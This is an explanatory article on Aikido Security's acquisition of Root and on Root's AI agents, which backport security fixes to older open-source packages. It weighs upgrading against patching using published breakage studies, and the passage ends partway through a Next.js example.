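# Aikido's acquisition of Root and the use of AI to patch open-source software

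## The acquisition and the problem of vulnerable dependencies

Aikido Security is a Belgian company that sells software for finding and fixing security flaws. On 30 June 2026 it announced that it had acquired Root, a startup based in Boston with a development centre in Tel Aviv. Root repairs known flaws in open-source software, the freely published code that almost every commercial application contains. Users usually fix a flaw in such code by installing a newer version. Root's AI agents instead repair the version a customer already runs, so the customer can remove the flaw without taking on the newer version's other changes.

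SiliconANGLE published *Aikido acquires Root to patch open-source software without forced upgrades* (2026) on the day of the announcement, and The Next Web followed with *Aikido buys Root to patch open source with AI* (2026) on 1 July. Aikido did not disclose the price. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist estimated it at $70 million to $100 million in *Cyber unicorn Aikido acquires Israeli startup Root for $70-$100 million*.

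Two products came with the deal. Aikido Libraries supplies patched copies of the packages that developers build into their applications. Aikido Images does the same for container images, the packaged file systems in which many applications run. Both were already in production and available to every Aikido customer, according to manda.be's *Aikido acquires Root to revolutionize open source supply chain security*. By December 2026, Aikido's website menu listed "CVE-Free Libraries" and, under its cloud products, "Hardened Images".

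### The two companies

Willem Delbare, Roeland Delrue and Felix Garriau founded Aikido in Ghent in 2022, according to Solutions Magazine's *A unique position in cybersecurity*. Delbare says they were developers tired of "suffering security instead of mastering it". Their platform, also built for developers, checks source code, cloud settings and running applications in one place. In January 2026 Aikido raised $60 million at a valuation of $1 billion in a round led by the investment firm DST Global, according to its own release in GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases*. Belga's *Ghent cyber firm Aikido becomes Belgian tech unicorn after $60m funding round* counts it as the seventh Belgian technology company to reach that valuation. In May it announced a US headquarters in Chicago.

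Before Root, Aikido bought three other companies during 2025. It bought Trag, which reviews code with AI, and then Allseek and Haicker, which both automate penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points). All three help find flaws, whereas Root fixes them. When Aikido raised another $370 million at a valuation of $4 billion on 3 December 2026, Delbare explained the priority on fixes. He argued that AI has made detection cheap for everyone and "the bottleneck is getting fixes into production." *Cyber bonanza* (Riley, 2026) put Aikido's staff at 400 by then and its users at more than 200,000 teams, about twice the figure that Aikido gave at the time of the Root deal.

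Root began in 2020 as Slim.AI. Calcalist names its founders as Ian Riopel, who was chief executive at the time of the sale, John Amaral, Benji Kalman and Mickey Gordon. Slim.AI was behind Slim Toolkit, a popular open-source tool that makes container images smaller by leaving out files the application does not use. A smaller image is quicker to move around, and it is also somewhat safer, since any flaws in the discarded files go with them. Shrinking does nothing, however, for flaws in the files that the application does use. The company moved from shrinking images to securing them, and in 2025 it took the name Root. It had raised $37.6 million by the time of the sale, SiliconANGLE reports, of which $31 million came in a single round in 2022. (Calcalist gives about $31 million as the total, which looks like that one round.)

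Root is headquartered in Boston, according to The Next Web and EM360Tech's company profile, *Root*, so Calcalist's description of it as an Israeli company is only partly right. Calcalist counts about 25 employees, roughly 15 of them in Tel Aviv. Aikido plans to open a development centre in Israel, which would absorb all of Root's employees and then hire more. It is unclear what that means for the ten or so who work elsewhere.

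Aikido had sold Root's work for about a year before it bought the company. In a July 2025 release on Business Wire, Root announced that it was supplying Aikido with patched base images, which developers use as the foundation for their own container images. Aikido's customers could switch to the patched images with one click inside its platform. The acquisition extended this arrangement from images to individual packages.

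### What an application is made of

An invented example shows what Root repairs. A bakery takes cake orders through a small web application. Its only developer wrote the order form and the price list but did not want to write invoicing code, so they installed a free package called invoice-maker from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. A registry is a server from which developers' tools download packages. PyPI is the equivalent for Python.

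Invoice-maker is now a *dependency* of the bakery's application, meaning a package written by others that the application needs to run. Invoice-maker itself depends on a second package, text-template, to place names and addresses on the page. This makes text-template an *indirect dependency* of the bakery's application. The bakery's developer never chose it and may not know it exists, yet the server runs its code with every order.

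```
bakery-orders
└── invoice-maker 2.3.1
    └── text-template 1.4.0
```

The numbers are *pinned versions*, which the developer has fixed in a configuration file so that each installation fetches exactly the same code. Without the pins, a fresh installation might fetch a newer release that behaves differently, and a customer would be the first to notice. Real applications often have hundreds of entries in such a tree, most of them indirect.

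The developer packs the application into a *container image* to run it on a rented server. The image holds the bakery's own code, both packages, the program that executes JavaScript, and a cut-down copy of a Linux system such as Debian, including libraries for tasks such as encryption and compression. The bakery depends on strangers' code in two layers, the application packages and the system packages underneath. Aikido Libraries covers the application packages, and Aikido Images covers the image as a whole.

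Suppose a researcher discovers that text-template executes certain characters in a customer's name as program code. Anyone who can fill in the order form can then run commands on the bakery's server. A flaw that an attacker can use like this is called a *vulnerability*. Once it is public, it has a *CVE*, an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The bakery's *scanner*, a tool that lists the packages in an application and looks up each name and version in databases of known vulnerabilities, then starts reporting text-template 1.4.0 as vulnerable.

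A scanner of this kind can only find flaws that somebody has already recorded. The manda.be article calls the contents of Aikido Libraries and Aikido Images "vulnerability-free", but no supplier can know that about any sizeable piece of software. Aikido's website uses the more modest term "CVE-free", which means that no known flaw is outstanding, though researchers may still find new ones.

The project that writes text-template, called its *upstream*, fixes the flaw in version 3.0.0. That version also renames the function that invoice-maker calls, so if the bakery forces the new version in, every invoice fails. A change like this rename is called a *breaking change*. The bakery can do little about it because the code that needs adjusting belongs to the maintainers of invoice-maker, who may update it soon or never.

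A *backport* avoids the problem by adding only the security fix from 3.0.0 to 1.4.0, without the renamed function or other changes. The bakery then installs the repaired 1.4.0, which should otherwise behave as before. In an easy case, this means copying three lines. It is often harder because the code around those lines may have changed between the two versions, so that the fix relies on a helper function that 1.4.0 lacks or belongs in a file that did not exist yet. The developer then has to understand why the fix works and write an equivalent for the older code. Root gives this job to AI agents, which the company says finish in 15 to 40 minutes what can take weeks by hand.

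### How one flaw reaches many applications

If 200 other packages used text-template, and 500 applications used each of those, one mistake by text-template's maintainer would reach up to 100,000 applications, few of whose owners would have heard of the package.

This happened on a large scale in December 2021 with Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write logs, which are records of what a program has done. When a message contained a certain kind of expression, Log4j evaluated it, and one such expression made it look something up at an address on the network. An attacker could write an expression that pointed to their own server, and a vulnerable application would fetch code from there and run it. Getting the expression into the log was easy because applications log many things that outsiders supply, such as usernames, search terms and the text a browser sends to identify itself.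 The flaw is known as Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228).

Finding the library was a large part of the work. Many Java programs depended on Log4j indirectly, and it was often in an archive file nested inside another. Companies also ran it within products they had bought, where only the vendor could replace it. The Apache Software Foundation, Log4j's upstream, released a fix in version 2.15.0, found it incomplete, and released further versions within days. These needed Java 8. Some users on older versions of Java could not upgrade even in an emergency, so Apache backported the fix to two older lines of Log4j, as 2.12.2 and 2.3.1.

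It is uncertain how much vulnerable Log4j is still in use. The Next Web writes that Log4Shell "still runs in millions of systems today", and manda.be describes it as "still lingering in millions of systems". Neither gives a source, a date or a method of counting, and their similar wording suggests that both took the claim from the publicity for the deal. The figure is best read as a claim in the seller's interest, though the general idea is plausible, because old copies survive in devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates, in internal programs that nobody maintains, and in products where an upgrade would break something else.

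In 2026, a flaw in Brotli, software that compresses web traffic, spread in much the same way. Aikido's *Node2Shell Brotli vuln (CVE-2026-111497) evolves to HTTP2Shell* describes how it affects many libraries and applications that communicate over the web and have one of two Brotli packages installed. Aikido gives the conventional advice to check the installed version and upgrade to the fixed one. Repairing old versions is meant for users who cannot upgrade, or cannot do so soon enough.

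### Backporting before AI

Linux distributions, the projects and companies that assemble complete Linux systems from thousands of open-source packages, have backported security fixes for decades. Debian largely freezes the versions of its packages when it publishes a stable release. Red Hat sells Red Hat Enterprise Linux to companies that want the same system to keep working for ten years. Both promise their users that little will change, so their engineers add security fixes to the old versions.

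Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is a good example. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. OpenSSL fixed it in version 1.0.1g, but Debian's stable release at the time contained 1.0.1e. Debian kept that version, applied the fix to it and published the result as 1.0.1e-2+deb7u5. Red Hat did the same, with its own suffix. Users received the fix through an ordinary system update and noticed no other difference. A scanner that checked only for "1.0.1e" would have kept reporting the flaw, because the original 1.0.1e was vulnerable.

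This arrangement covers only the packages that a distribution ships. In the bakery's image, Debian maintains the encryption library but not invoice-maker or text-template, which the developer installed directly from npm at a version the developer chose. Usually nobody does Debian's job for packages like these. Upstream maintainers, many of them volunteers, tend to fix only the newest version and perhaps one or two earlier release lines.

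Sometimes the fix has not reached any release. In the podcast episode *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses research into what Nisimi calls backport gaps, which are security fixes that are on a project's main branch, where its developers do their current work, but not in a released version. Bressers remarks that these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Attackers can find them too, because the main branch of an open-source project is public, and a fix there shows roughly where the vulnerability is in the released version that people are using.

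Root extends the distributions' practice to application packages, with AI doing most of the work. npm and PyPI have far too many packages, with too many old versions still pinned by users, for teams of engineers to maintain by hand. Given the lower cost of patching with AI, Root's founders, Gordon and Kalman, told Calcalist that companies should stop debating which vulnerabilities deserve attention and simply fix them in the versions they run.

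Anyone can inspect some of the results. OSV, a public database used by vulnerability scanners, has a category for the npm packages Root has repaired. One record, *ROOT-APP-NPM-CVE-2025-1647* (2026), concerns a medium-severity flaw in Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for laying out web pages. It is dated 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the announcement. Root publishes its repaired copy under its own account as @rootio/bootstrap, and the record lists fixed versions for more than one release.

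## Choosing whether to upgrade, replace or patch a vulnerable package

The bakery's developer must decide what to do about a scanner report on text-template 1.4.0. In a statement that SiliconANGLE quoted, Aikido's chief executive, Willem Delbare, said developers in this position can either "upgrade and likely break your application" or "migrate to a vendor's locked-down replacement", and that neither option works for most companies.

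The developer can also leave the vulnerable package unchanged and block the attack elsewhere, buy a repaired copy from a company that maintains old versions, or edit the faulty file on the server. Root's backports compete with all of these options.

### Upgrading

To upgrade, a developer changes a version number in a configuration file, installs the new release and runs the tests. The new release is free, includes every fix the package's maintainers have made, and is a version they still support, but it also includes everything else they have changed.

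A package's version number should indicate whether upgrading could break software that uses it. Under *semantic versioning*, a convention that nobody enforces, the maintainer of a package at version 2.3.1 raises the last number for a fix (a patch release), the middle one for a compatible addition (a minor release) and the first for a breaking change (a major release). By default, npm accepts new minor and patch releases automatically, whereas Maven, the main package system for Java, uses exact versions. According to *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025), the likely reason is that many Java libraries have ignored the convention.

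Most security fixes need only a patch or minor release. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) examined six months of findings from Snyk customers. For about a quarter of the findings, the nearest fixed version was a new major release. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells a scanner and an AI repair agent.

Researchers have used several methods to measure how often upgrades break software. *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) covered 384 randomly chosen npm packages. The researchers reran the tests of 3,230 past releases in which a dependency had changed, then traced each failure to its cause by hand. Patch releases, supposedly the safest kind, caused 28 of the 64 breaks, as many as minor releases did. Few major releases appear in the data because the study was limited to updates that npm installs automatically. Indirect dependencies, like the bakery's text-template,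 caused 57.8% of the breaks.

In *PCREQ*, Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested 34 scientific and machine-learning Python programs from GitHub. They upgraded one PyPI library at a time to each of its later versions and ran the program after each upgrade. The resulting failure rate covers both small and large version jumps. It is probably higher than it would be for ordinary software, because these programs depend on fast-changing libraries such as PyTorch, and because one removed function can cause a crash in every later version that lacks it.

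*Breaking Bad?* (2021) examines random samples from 293,817 cases in which a project used a Maven library that later had a new release. A program checked whether the project's code relied on anything the next release had removed or changed. This method finds code that would no longer compile or link, but misses functions that start returning different results.

Pasiunaite and colleagues' study is the closest to the bakery's situation because all the upgrades in it fix known vulnerabilities. They studied 307 upgrades that Snyk's scanner recommended in 43 Java, JavaScript and Python projects. In one test, they changed only the package's version, then checked that the dependencies installed, the flaw was gone, the project built, and every test that had passed before still passed.

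| Study | Source of packages | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I depended on you and you broke me* | npm | A dependency's new release made tests fail | 11.7% of packages, at least once |
| Lei and colleagues | PyPI | The program crashed after the upgrade | 19.4% of upgrades |
| *Breaking Bad?* | Maven | The project used code that the next release removed or altered | 5.0% for patch, 7.8% for minor, 11.7% for major releases |
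| Pasiunaite and colleagues | Maven, npm and PyPI | Installation, build or tests failed, or the flaw remained | 33% for patch, 42% for minor, 75% for major releases |

The last row looks much worse partly because it counts as failures upgrades that broke nothing but left the flaw in place. In 75 of the 163 failures, the application could still reach the vulnerable code by another path. The failure rate counting only breakage was 36%. The test was also deliberately crude. It never tried a second version or upgraded related packages together, both of which a developer would do.

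Delbare's "likely" is therefore too strong for the typical security fix, which needs only a patch or minor release. It may well be right for a major release that a team installs without changing its own code. But developers do adapt their code, and AI can now do much of that work. In the same benchmark, Snyk's agent got 81% of major upgrades through all the checks, and edited the application's own source code in about half of those. Snyk designed the benchmark, so it had an interest in that result. The upgrades that all three agents tested failed to complete were mostly moves between generations of large Java frameworks such as Spring.

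Upgrading across many versions at once also carries a greater risk of breakage. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies, including one of Maven in which 4.35% of updates to the next version broke the project, compared with 11.58% of updates straight to the latest. A team that has put off upgrading for years faces the larger risk. Chen and colleagues also caution that observed breakage is low partly because many teams avoid upgrading.

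Aikido's own product fits poorly with Delbare's claim. Shah's *Introducing Upgrade Impact Analysis* describes an Aikido feature that reads a new version's list of changes and marks the upgrade as safe, as containing breaking changes, or as needing a manual check. It then searches the customer's code for uses of whatever changed. Aikido's *Breaking changes & upgrade impact analysis* explains that a breaking change may be in a function the customer never calls. The feature is useful because many upgrades are harmless and developers cannot easily tell which ones.

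Passing tests do not prove that an upgrade is safe either. Developers mostly test their own logic and rarely write tests for the libraries they use, according to *BreakGuard* (2026). Chen and colleagues give an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python. Version 0.22 changed a default setting, and one unchanged program's accuracy rose from 5% to 82% without any error message, though such a change could also have lowered it.

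### Malware in new releases

SiliconANGLE's report on the deal adds a second objection to upgrading, that it can "pull in fresh malware". *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 31 March 2026, when attackers used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. These versions added a dependency that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine.

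In an earlier attack, intruders took over the automated build process of the image-recognition package Ultralytics. Within a week, they released four malicious versions containing software that mined cryptocurrency for them. The first, 8.3.41, looked like a routine patch release. The project's public source code stayed clean throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the attack.

Both attacks worked through brand-new releases. A fix that came out three months ago is much less likely to contain malware, because researchers and automated scanners have had time to examine it. The risk of malware is therefore a strong reason not to install every release within hours, but it is little reason to avoid upgrading to a version that has been in wide use for a while.

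Many teams now apply this reasoning as a rule by setting a *cooldown*, which makes a tool ignore a new release until it has been public for some days. npm and several other package managers offer cooldowns, and Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing upgrades automatically, added them in July 2025. Tanaka and colleagues found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. Of the adopters that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. Of the 92 decisions whose motive the researchers could establish, 83 were motivated by security.

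A cooldown works only if somebody finds the problem in a release before the wait ends. In 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks, so a seven-day wait would not have stopped it.

The greater difficulty is that a cooldown also delays security fixes, because each fix is a new release. Suppose text-template's maintainer publishes a fix on Monday and announces the flaw the same day. With a seven-day cooldown, the bakery runs the vulnerable version until the following Monday, while anyone can study the fix and work out how to exploit the flaw. Upgrade bots are already late because they run on a schedule, and *YUL* (2026) describes how cooldowns add days to that delay.

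Cooldowns, which delay upgrades to new releases, usually exempt security fixes. Dependabot, for example, does not apply its cooldown to upgrades it proposes because of a known vulnerability. This exemption depends on somebody having recorded the flaw, so if a maintainer fixes it quietly, the release is delayed like any other. A backport leaves out the rest of the new release and any malware in it, but the patched package is itself new, so the customer relies on the supplier's checks instead of a waiting period.

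### Leaving the package as it is

Doing nothing is by far the most common response. In Snyk's customer data, 94% of findings had a known fixed version, yet 89% were still open. Customers had resolved about 10% and formally marked only 1% as ignored, so they rarely recorded a decision to accept the risk.

Accepting the vulnerability can be sensible if the bakery's application never calls the faulty function, or runs only on an internal machine with trusted users, because an attacker may be unable to exploit it. Leaving the package unchanged also avoids the risk that an update or patch breaks the application. But the vulnerability may become exploitable if someone later adds a feature that uses the function.

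A team can also *mitigate* the flaw, which means blocking the attack without repairing the code. The bakery could reject names that contain the dangerous characters before they reach text-template. This takes minutes, so it suits an emergency, but it fails if an attacker finds a route the developer did not think of, such as the delivery address. During Log4Shell, Apache at first recommended a setting that switched off the dangerous lookups, but later withdrew the advice because some attacks still got through.

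### Moving to rebuilt packages

Chainguard is an obvious candidate for the "locked-down replacement" that Delbare mentions without naming a company. It rebuilds Java, JavaScript and Python packages from their public source code on its own systems. Customers set their package managers to download from Chainguard instead of npm, PyPI or Maven Central.

Chainguard presents rebuilding packages from source mainly as protection against malware. If attackers tamper with a package while it is being built or distributed, as in the Ultralytics case, a version rebuilt from the clean source won't contain their changes. Rebuilding would not help by itself if attackers had altered the source.

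Chainguard says it also backports fixes, much as Root does. It fixes flaws of high and critical severity in older versions that customers still use, particularly where the upstream project no longer patches them. A suffix marks the patched copy, so version 3.18.0 of a Java library becomes 3.18.0-0.cgr.1. Chainguard offers this for all three languages. A customer who wants an old version with only the security fix can get it without Root if Chainguard covers the package and the flaw is rated high or critical.

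"Locked-down" fairly describes Chainguard's default settings, which give customers only packages that Chainguard has built. Customers can turn on a fallback to the public registries, with a malware scan and a seven-day cooldown. The cooldown then also applies to Chainguard's own builds, so that packages that depend on each other become available together.

Switching to Chainguard's packages takes some work, although the application's own code can usually stay the same. Package managers use checksums to verify downloads, and Chainguard's files have different checksums from the originals, so installations can fail until the team updates its recorded checksums and clears old copies from its caches. Chainguard can't supply some packages because they have no public source code or their licence forbids redistribution. It also stops fixing a version six months after upstream ends support, which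 rules it out for the oldest applications.

The phrase fits Chainguard's container images better than its libraries. The images use the company's own Linux distribution, so a team that has built everything on Debian has to switch distributions to use them. For application packages, the contrast with Root is smaller than Delbare suggests, since Root's repaired copy of Bootstrap is also a vendor's replacement for the original.

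### Buying or applying a fix for the old version

HeroDevs specialises in software that its original developers no longer maintain. Its example is AngularJS 1.8.3, a version of a framework for building web pages. Support ended in December 2021, and a flaw made public in 2024 (CVE-2024-21490) has no upstream patch. Moving to modern Angular means rewriting much of an application. HeroDevs instead sells a compatible copy that its engineers keep patching within a time set by contract. Some of these engineers created or maintained the original frameworks. The company uses AI to search for unmaintained packages, but says that people build and review each replacement.

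This suits a company whose business depends on one large, old framework. It is less useful to the bakery, whose vulnerable package is small and little-known. HeroDevs reports having repaired more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in total, and a customer whose vulnerability is not among them has to request a fix.

Aikido has offered a similar service through a partnership with TuxCare, which maintains patched versions of unsupported packages. When a customer's only other choice is a risky upgrade, Aikido suggests TuxCare's version. Delbare's account of the market also omits this option.

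Socket, another security company, patches a package's files in place. Its tool downloads a patch, checks that each file matches the version Socket made the patch for, and swaps in the repaired file. The package keeps its name, version and registry, and one command restores the original.

Every fresh installation replaces the patched file with the vulnerable one, so Socket's tool adds a script to the project that reapplies the patches after each `npm install`. Some teams disable installation scripts because malware often uses them. In that case, the application ships with the flaw unless somebody applies the patch separately. A build that checks for the patched files before release would catch this.

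Root supplies a patched copy of the whole package. It backports a fix when the package's maintainers have already fixed the flaw in a newer version, the customer cannot safely upgrade, and the fix can be separated cleanly from the newer version's other changes. For system packages in a container image, Root uses the Linux distribution's own update where one exists, so some of the fixes customers receive come from Debian or Red Hat. People review each backport before customers receive it.

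A backport suits the bakery because upgrading text-template would certainly break its invoices, large suppliers probably haven't heard of the package, and the fix is only three lines long. A backport is a poor choice when upstream fixed the flaw by redesigning half the package.

Root also states that it never changes how a package behaves. That can't be strictly true, because a security fix has to change at least the behaviour that attackers exploit, and some users may depend on that behaviour. For example, if another shop put small pieces of code into its customer names to format them, both the repaired text-template 1.4.0 and version 3.0.0 would break its invoices. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary bug fixes also sometimes break programs that rely on the bug.

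### When a backport is cheaper

Suppose the bakery's scanner next reports a flaw in date-picker, a package that the order form uses directly. Upgrading takes the developer one hour, including tests. If the new version breaks the form, fixing the form takes another ten hours. Installing a ready-made backport takes two hours, because the developer has to configure the new source, read the change and run the tests.

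If *p* is the chance that the upgrade breaks something, the upgrade takes 1 + 10*p* hours on average. That equals the two hours for the backport when *p* is 10%. Below that the bakery should upgrade, and above it the backport is quicker. The published rates fall on both sides:

| Chance of breakage | Upgrade | Ready-made backport |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% (patch release, *Breaking Bad?*) | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
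| 7.8% (minor release, *Breaking Bad?*) | 1.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 11.7% (major release, *Breaking Bad?*) | 2.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 36% (security upgrades without code changes, Pasiunaite and colleagues) | 4.6 hours | 2 hours |

The answer also depends on who writes the backport. If the developer had to write it by hand in 12 hours, it would never save time, because even an upgrade that was certain to break the form would take only 11. Backporting by hand makes sense when the alternative is a major migration. If repairs took 60 hours instead of 10, backporting would take less time on average once the chance of breakage passed about 18%.

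New flaws keep turning up in old versions, and each one needs another backport. Suppose that once the bakery has upgraded, later fixes arrive as patch releases that take 1.5 hours each, while every backport takes two. With a 36% chance of breakage, upgrading initially takes 2.6 hours more than backporting on average, then saves half an hour on each later flaw. By the seventh flaw, counting the first, upgrading has taken less time overall. A team that plans to retire an application next year should therefore lean towards backports, and one that expects to run it for ten years should lean towards upgrading. The supplier's subscription fee, which these hours leave out, is another reason to upgrade.

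Root's own figure for the cost of the alternative is much higher. In *Agentic Vulnerability Remediation*, Amaral (2026), Root's chief technology officer, estimates that each CVE fix typically costs a large company "over $650" and that Root's method costs "a fraction of that", without specifying the fraction. Amaral gives no sample, method or hourly rate for the $650, so it is a seller's estimate. If an engineer's hour costs $100, $650 pays for six and a half hours. The bakery's upgrades would take that long on average only if 55% of them broke something, well above the 36% that Pasiunaite and colleagues measured with no one adapting the code. A large company may have costs that the bakery does not, such as approvals and several rounds of testing, but some of those would apply to a backport too.

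## How Root's AI agents make a patch for an older version

Root calls its patching system Agentic Vulnerability Remediation (AVR). An *agent* here is a language model that works through a task using tools such as a code search or a compiler, and chooses each step based on the last result. Root splits the work among several kinds of agent. Its documentation describes these agents, as do articles by two of its founders, Amaral and Gordon (2026), in *See Exactly How Root Fixes Every CVE*.

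Root's workshop *Vibe Coding a Backport* gives the most concrete account of the process and lets anyone with an AI code editor make a patch by similar steps. Its example is Apache Airflow, a Python program that schedules data-processing jobs. Airflow hides passwords and other secrets in its logs, but version 2.10.5 did not treat proxy settings as secret, so login details in them could be logged (CVE-2025-68675). The Airflow project fixed this in 2.11.1. The backport consists of adding "proxy" and "proxies" to a list of fields to hide.

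### From a new CVE to a patched package

When a new CVE appears, Root collects the public advisory, the range of affected versions, the package's source code history and any known exploit. It then checks whether any active customer subscribes to the package. If none does, Root tracks the CVE but does not start its agents automatically. The patches Root has in stock therefore depend on what its customers run, and the first customer to use an unusual package may have to wait for a patch that later customers get immediately.

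Researcher agents start from the CVE, the package's name and the pinned version. They find the upstream change that fixed the flaw, then judge whether it can be applied to the old version and how much work that would take. They also have to check that the old version contains the flaw, since upstream may have introduced the faulty code later. In the workshop, this stage produces a `research.json` file, which for Airflow contains the recommendation "PROCEED".

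Other agents prepare the source code. The workshop requires two full copies of the project: a `fix-tree` with the upstream fix and a `target-tree` at the vulnerable version. Its rules don't let the agent work only from fragments it requests from GitHub. With both copies on disk, the agent can search the whole project for anything the fix relies on.

A Patcher agent then writes a *diff*, a list of the lines to remove and add, and keeps it as small as the fix allows. Root builds the patched package. If the build fails, the agents revise the patch and try again. Gordon describes this cycle as "plan → act → build → test → repeat until succeeded". The patch then goes through tests and a review.

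| Agent | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | CVE, package name and pinned version | Upstream's fix and a judgement on whether to backport it |
| Security Analyst | The research findings | A priority and a written report |
| Workspace Downloader | Package name and version | The exact source code to repair |
| Complexity Analyzer | The source code and upstream's fix | An estimate of how far the change reaches |
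| Patcher | The prepared code and the research | A minimal diff |

The roles come from Amaral, who does not list every input, so some entries in the middle column are inferred from the agent's task. It is also unclear when the Security Analyst acts. Amaral says it decides what is urgent before patching begins, while Gordon, writing less than three weeks later, says it reviews finished patches, so it may do both.

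Once a patch has passed, Root publishes the repaired package in its registries with three documents. The SBOM lists the package's components, the VEX statement records that the CVE no longer affects it, and a provenance record describes how Root built and tested it. Root signs the provenance record cryptographically so customers can confirm where the package came from, but the signature is not evidence that the patch works.

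### Where the fix comes from

Before writing a new patch for a CVE, the agents look for a fix that Root already has, which takes about a minute to deploy. If the bakery and a bookshop both run text-template 1.4.0, the same patch works for both. A bookshop running 1.2.0 needs its own patch, but the agents can build on the work they did for 1.4.0.

A single flaw can lead to many patched releases. OSV's *ROOT-APP-PYPI-CVE-2025-53365* covers a flaw in mcp, a Python package that connects AI models to other software. It lists 15 patched releases, based on eight old versions from 1.0.0 to 1.9.4. Three of the eight are on their third Root release. A later release may correct an earlier patch or add a fix for another flaw.

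Root's *Deep Dive* describes a fast process and a slow one for patching system packages, where Root prefers the Linux distribution's own update. The fast process scans a customer's image and applies the distribution updates and Root patches that already exist. Vulnerabilities that these don't fix go into a queue for the slow process, in which agents and people make the missing patches. The customer gets those patches the next time Root scans the image.

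For an application package, the maintainers may have released a small update themselves. Root considers using it if it contains only the security fix, breaks nothing and satisfies the customer's version constraint. Otherwise, Root backports the fix.

Root's documentation is inconsistent about flaws that nobody has fixed yet. For application packages, Root marks them "No Fix Available" and starts work once upstream has a fix. For image repair, Root promises that its experts and agents will "create a new patch from scratch" if upstream has none. That is much harder, because the agents have to work out the cause of the flaw from a report, without an existing fix to copy. Root may sometimes do it, but customers shouldn't count on it, since the deadlines in Root's service commitment only start once a candidate fix exists. This matters most to customers who run abandoned packages, because upstream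 will never supply a fix.

### Why backporting is hard

Many backports are easy. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) classified 619 backports that maintainers had made for packages on PyPI, Maven and npm. The maintainers reused the original fix unchanged in 48.0% of them, and only had to put it in a different place in another 25.8%. They had to rename something in 4.4%, and change the fix's logic or structure in 21.8%.

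Root's backports are probably harder, on average, than those in the sample. Maintainers choose which backports to make, and most of those in the sample crossed at most one major version. Customers need Root for the versions that maintainers leave unpatched. For instance, npm packages accounted for 30.1% of the recorded vulnerabilities across the three registries but only 11.5% of the backports.

The code that a patch changes can be in a different place in an older version. *PortGPT* (2025) describes a fix for CVE-2022-32250, a Linux kernel vulnerability, that changes two functions, one of which did not exist in the older kernel. Its code was inside another function in a different file. A tool that searches for the function by name finds nothing and may wrongly treat the old version as needing no repair there.

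Names and types change too, often with no sign near the lines being repaired. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short fix carried from the text editor Vim to Neovim, which is derived from it. Neovim had renamed one function that the fix used and changed the type of one of its inputs. It had also renamed an error message and changed the type of an input to a second function. An earlier AI tool copied the lines without accounting for these changes. Both editors are written in C, where a compiler catches such mistakes. In JavaScript or Python, a call to a missing function usually fails only when the program reaches that line, so the bakery might not discover the problem until a customer orders a cake.

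Sometimes the old version lacks a function that the fix depends on. Zhong and colleagues show a Java fix that adds one call to an existing function, which sets up a filter on incoming data. The older version had no such function, so its maintainers had to write one and also call it in a second place.

A small fix can require edits across a project when the way functions pass information to each other has changed. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux change that adds a setting to a bundle of data that several functions already share. The target, the kernel of the phone system GrapheneOS, had no such bundle, so the setting had to pass through a chain of four functions, each of which needed editing. The best tool in the paper's comparison made two edits, one of them wrong, and missed the other eight.

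In the workshop, Amaral warns that upstream fixes may also come mixed with new features, renamed code and updated dependencies, and that separating out the fix takes judgement. Leaving out too much is the more dangerous mistake. A patch that builds but leaves the flaw in place "can be worse than no patch", presumably because the customer stops worrying about it.

Differences in the flaw itself are the hardest to spot. *PortGPT* includes an invented example in which a program copies a user's input into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the input's length. The upstream fix stops the copy after 63 characters. The same fix would apply cleanly to the older version and build without errors, but the input could still overflow because that version reserves only 32 bytes. Whoever adapts the fix has to understand that the limit depends on the size of the space.

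Yang and colleagues examined 120 failed attempts at difficult backports. In 45.0%, the patch was empty, malformed, in the wrong place or full of unrelated edits. In 39.2%, the tool changed some of the necessary places and missed others. In another 8.3%, the patch used functions or types that the old version lacked, and in 6.7%, the tool misinterpreted something that existed in both versions. The tools used language models from 2024 or earlier, or none at all, so current models may fail in different proportions.

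### A worked example: Next.js

CVE-2025-29927 is a flaw in Next.js, a popular framework for building websites in JavaScript. Developers can add *middleware*, code that runs before the site answers a request, and many use it to check that a visitor has logged in. Middleware can send requests to the site, which could make it run again in an endless loop. To prevent this, Next.js marked its internal requests with a header, a labelled line sent with a request, and skipped the middleware for some marked requests. It did not check that the header came from inside the site, so an outsider could add it to a request and get past the login check.

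The fix makes the mark hard to forge. When the server starts, it generates a random identifier and attaches it to its own internal requests. It then ignores the mark on any request without that identifier. The maintainer ijjk (2025) applied this fix to version 14 in *Update middleware request header*, which changes three source files and a test. The Next.js maintainers later fixed versions 13 and 12 as well, according to Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025).

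| Release line | Upstream's first repaired version | Version Root lists as patched |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.2.3 (18 March 2025) | None |
| 14 | 14.2.25 (17 March 2025) | None |
| 13 | 13.5.9 (22 March 2025) | None |
| 12 | 12.3.5 (23 March 2025) | 12.3.4 |
| 11 | None | None |

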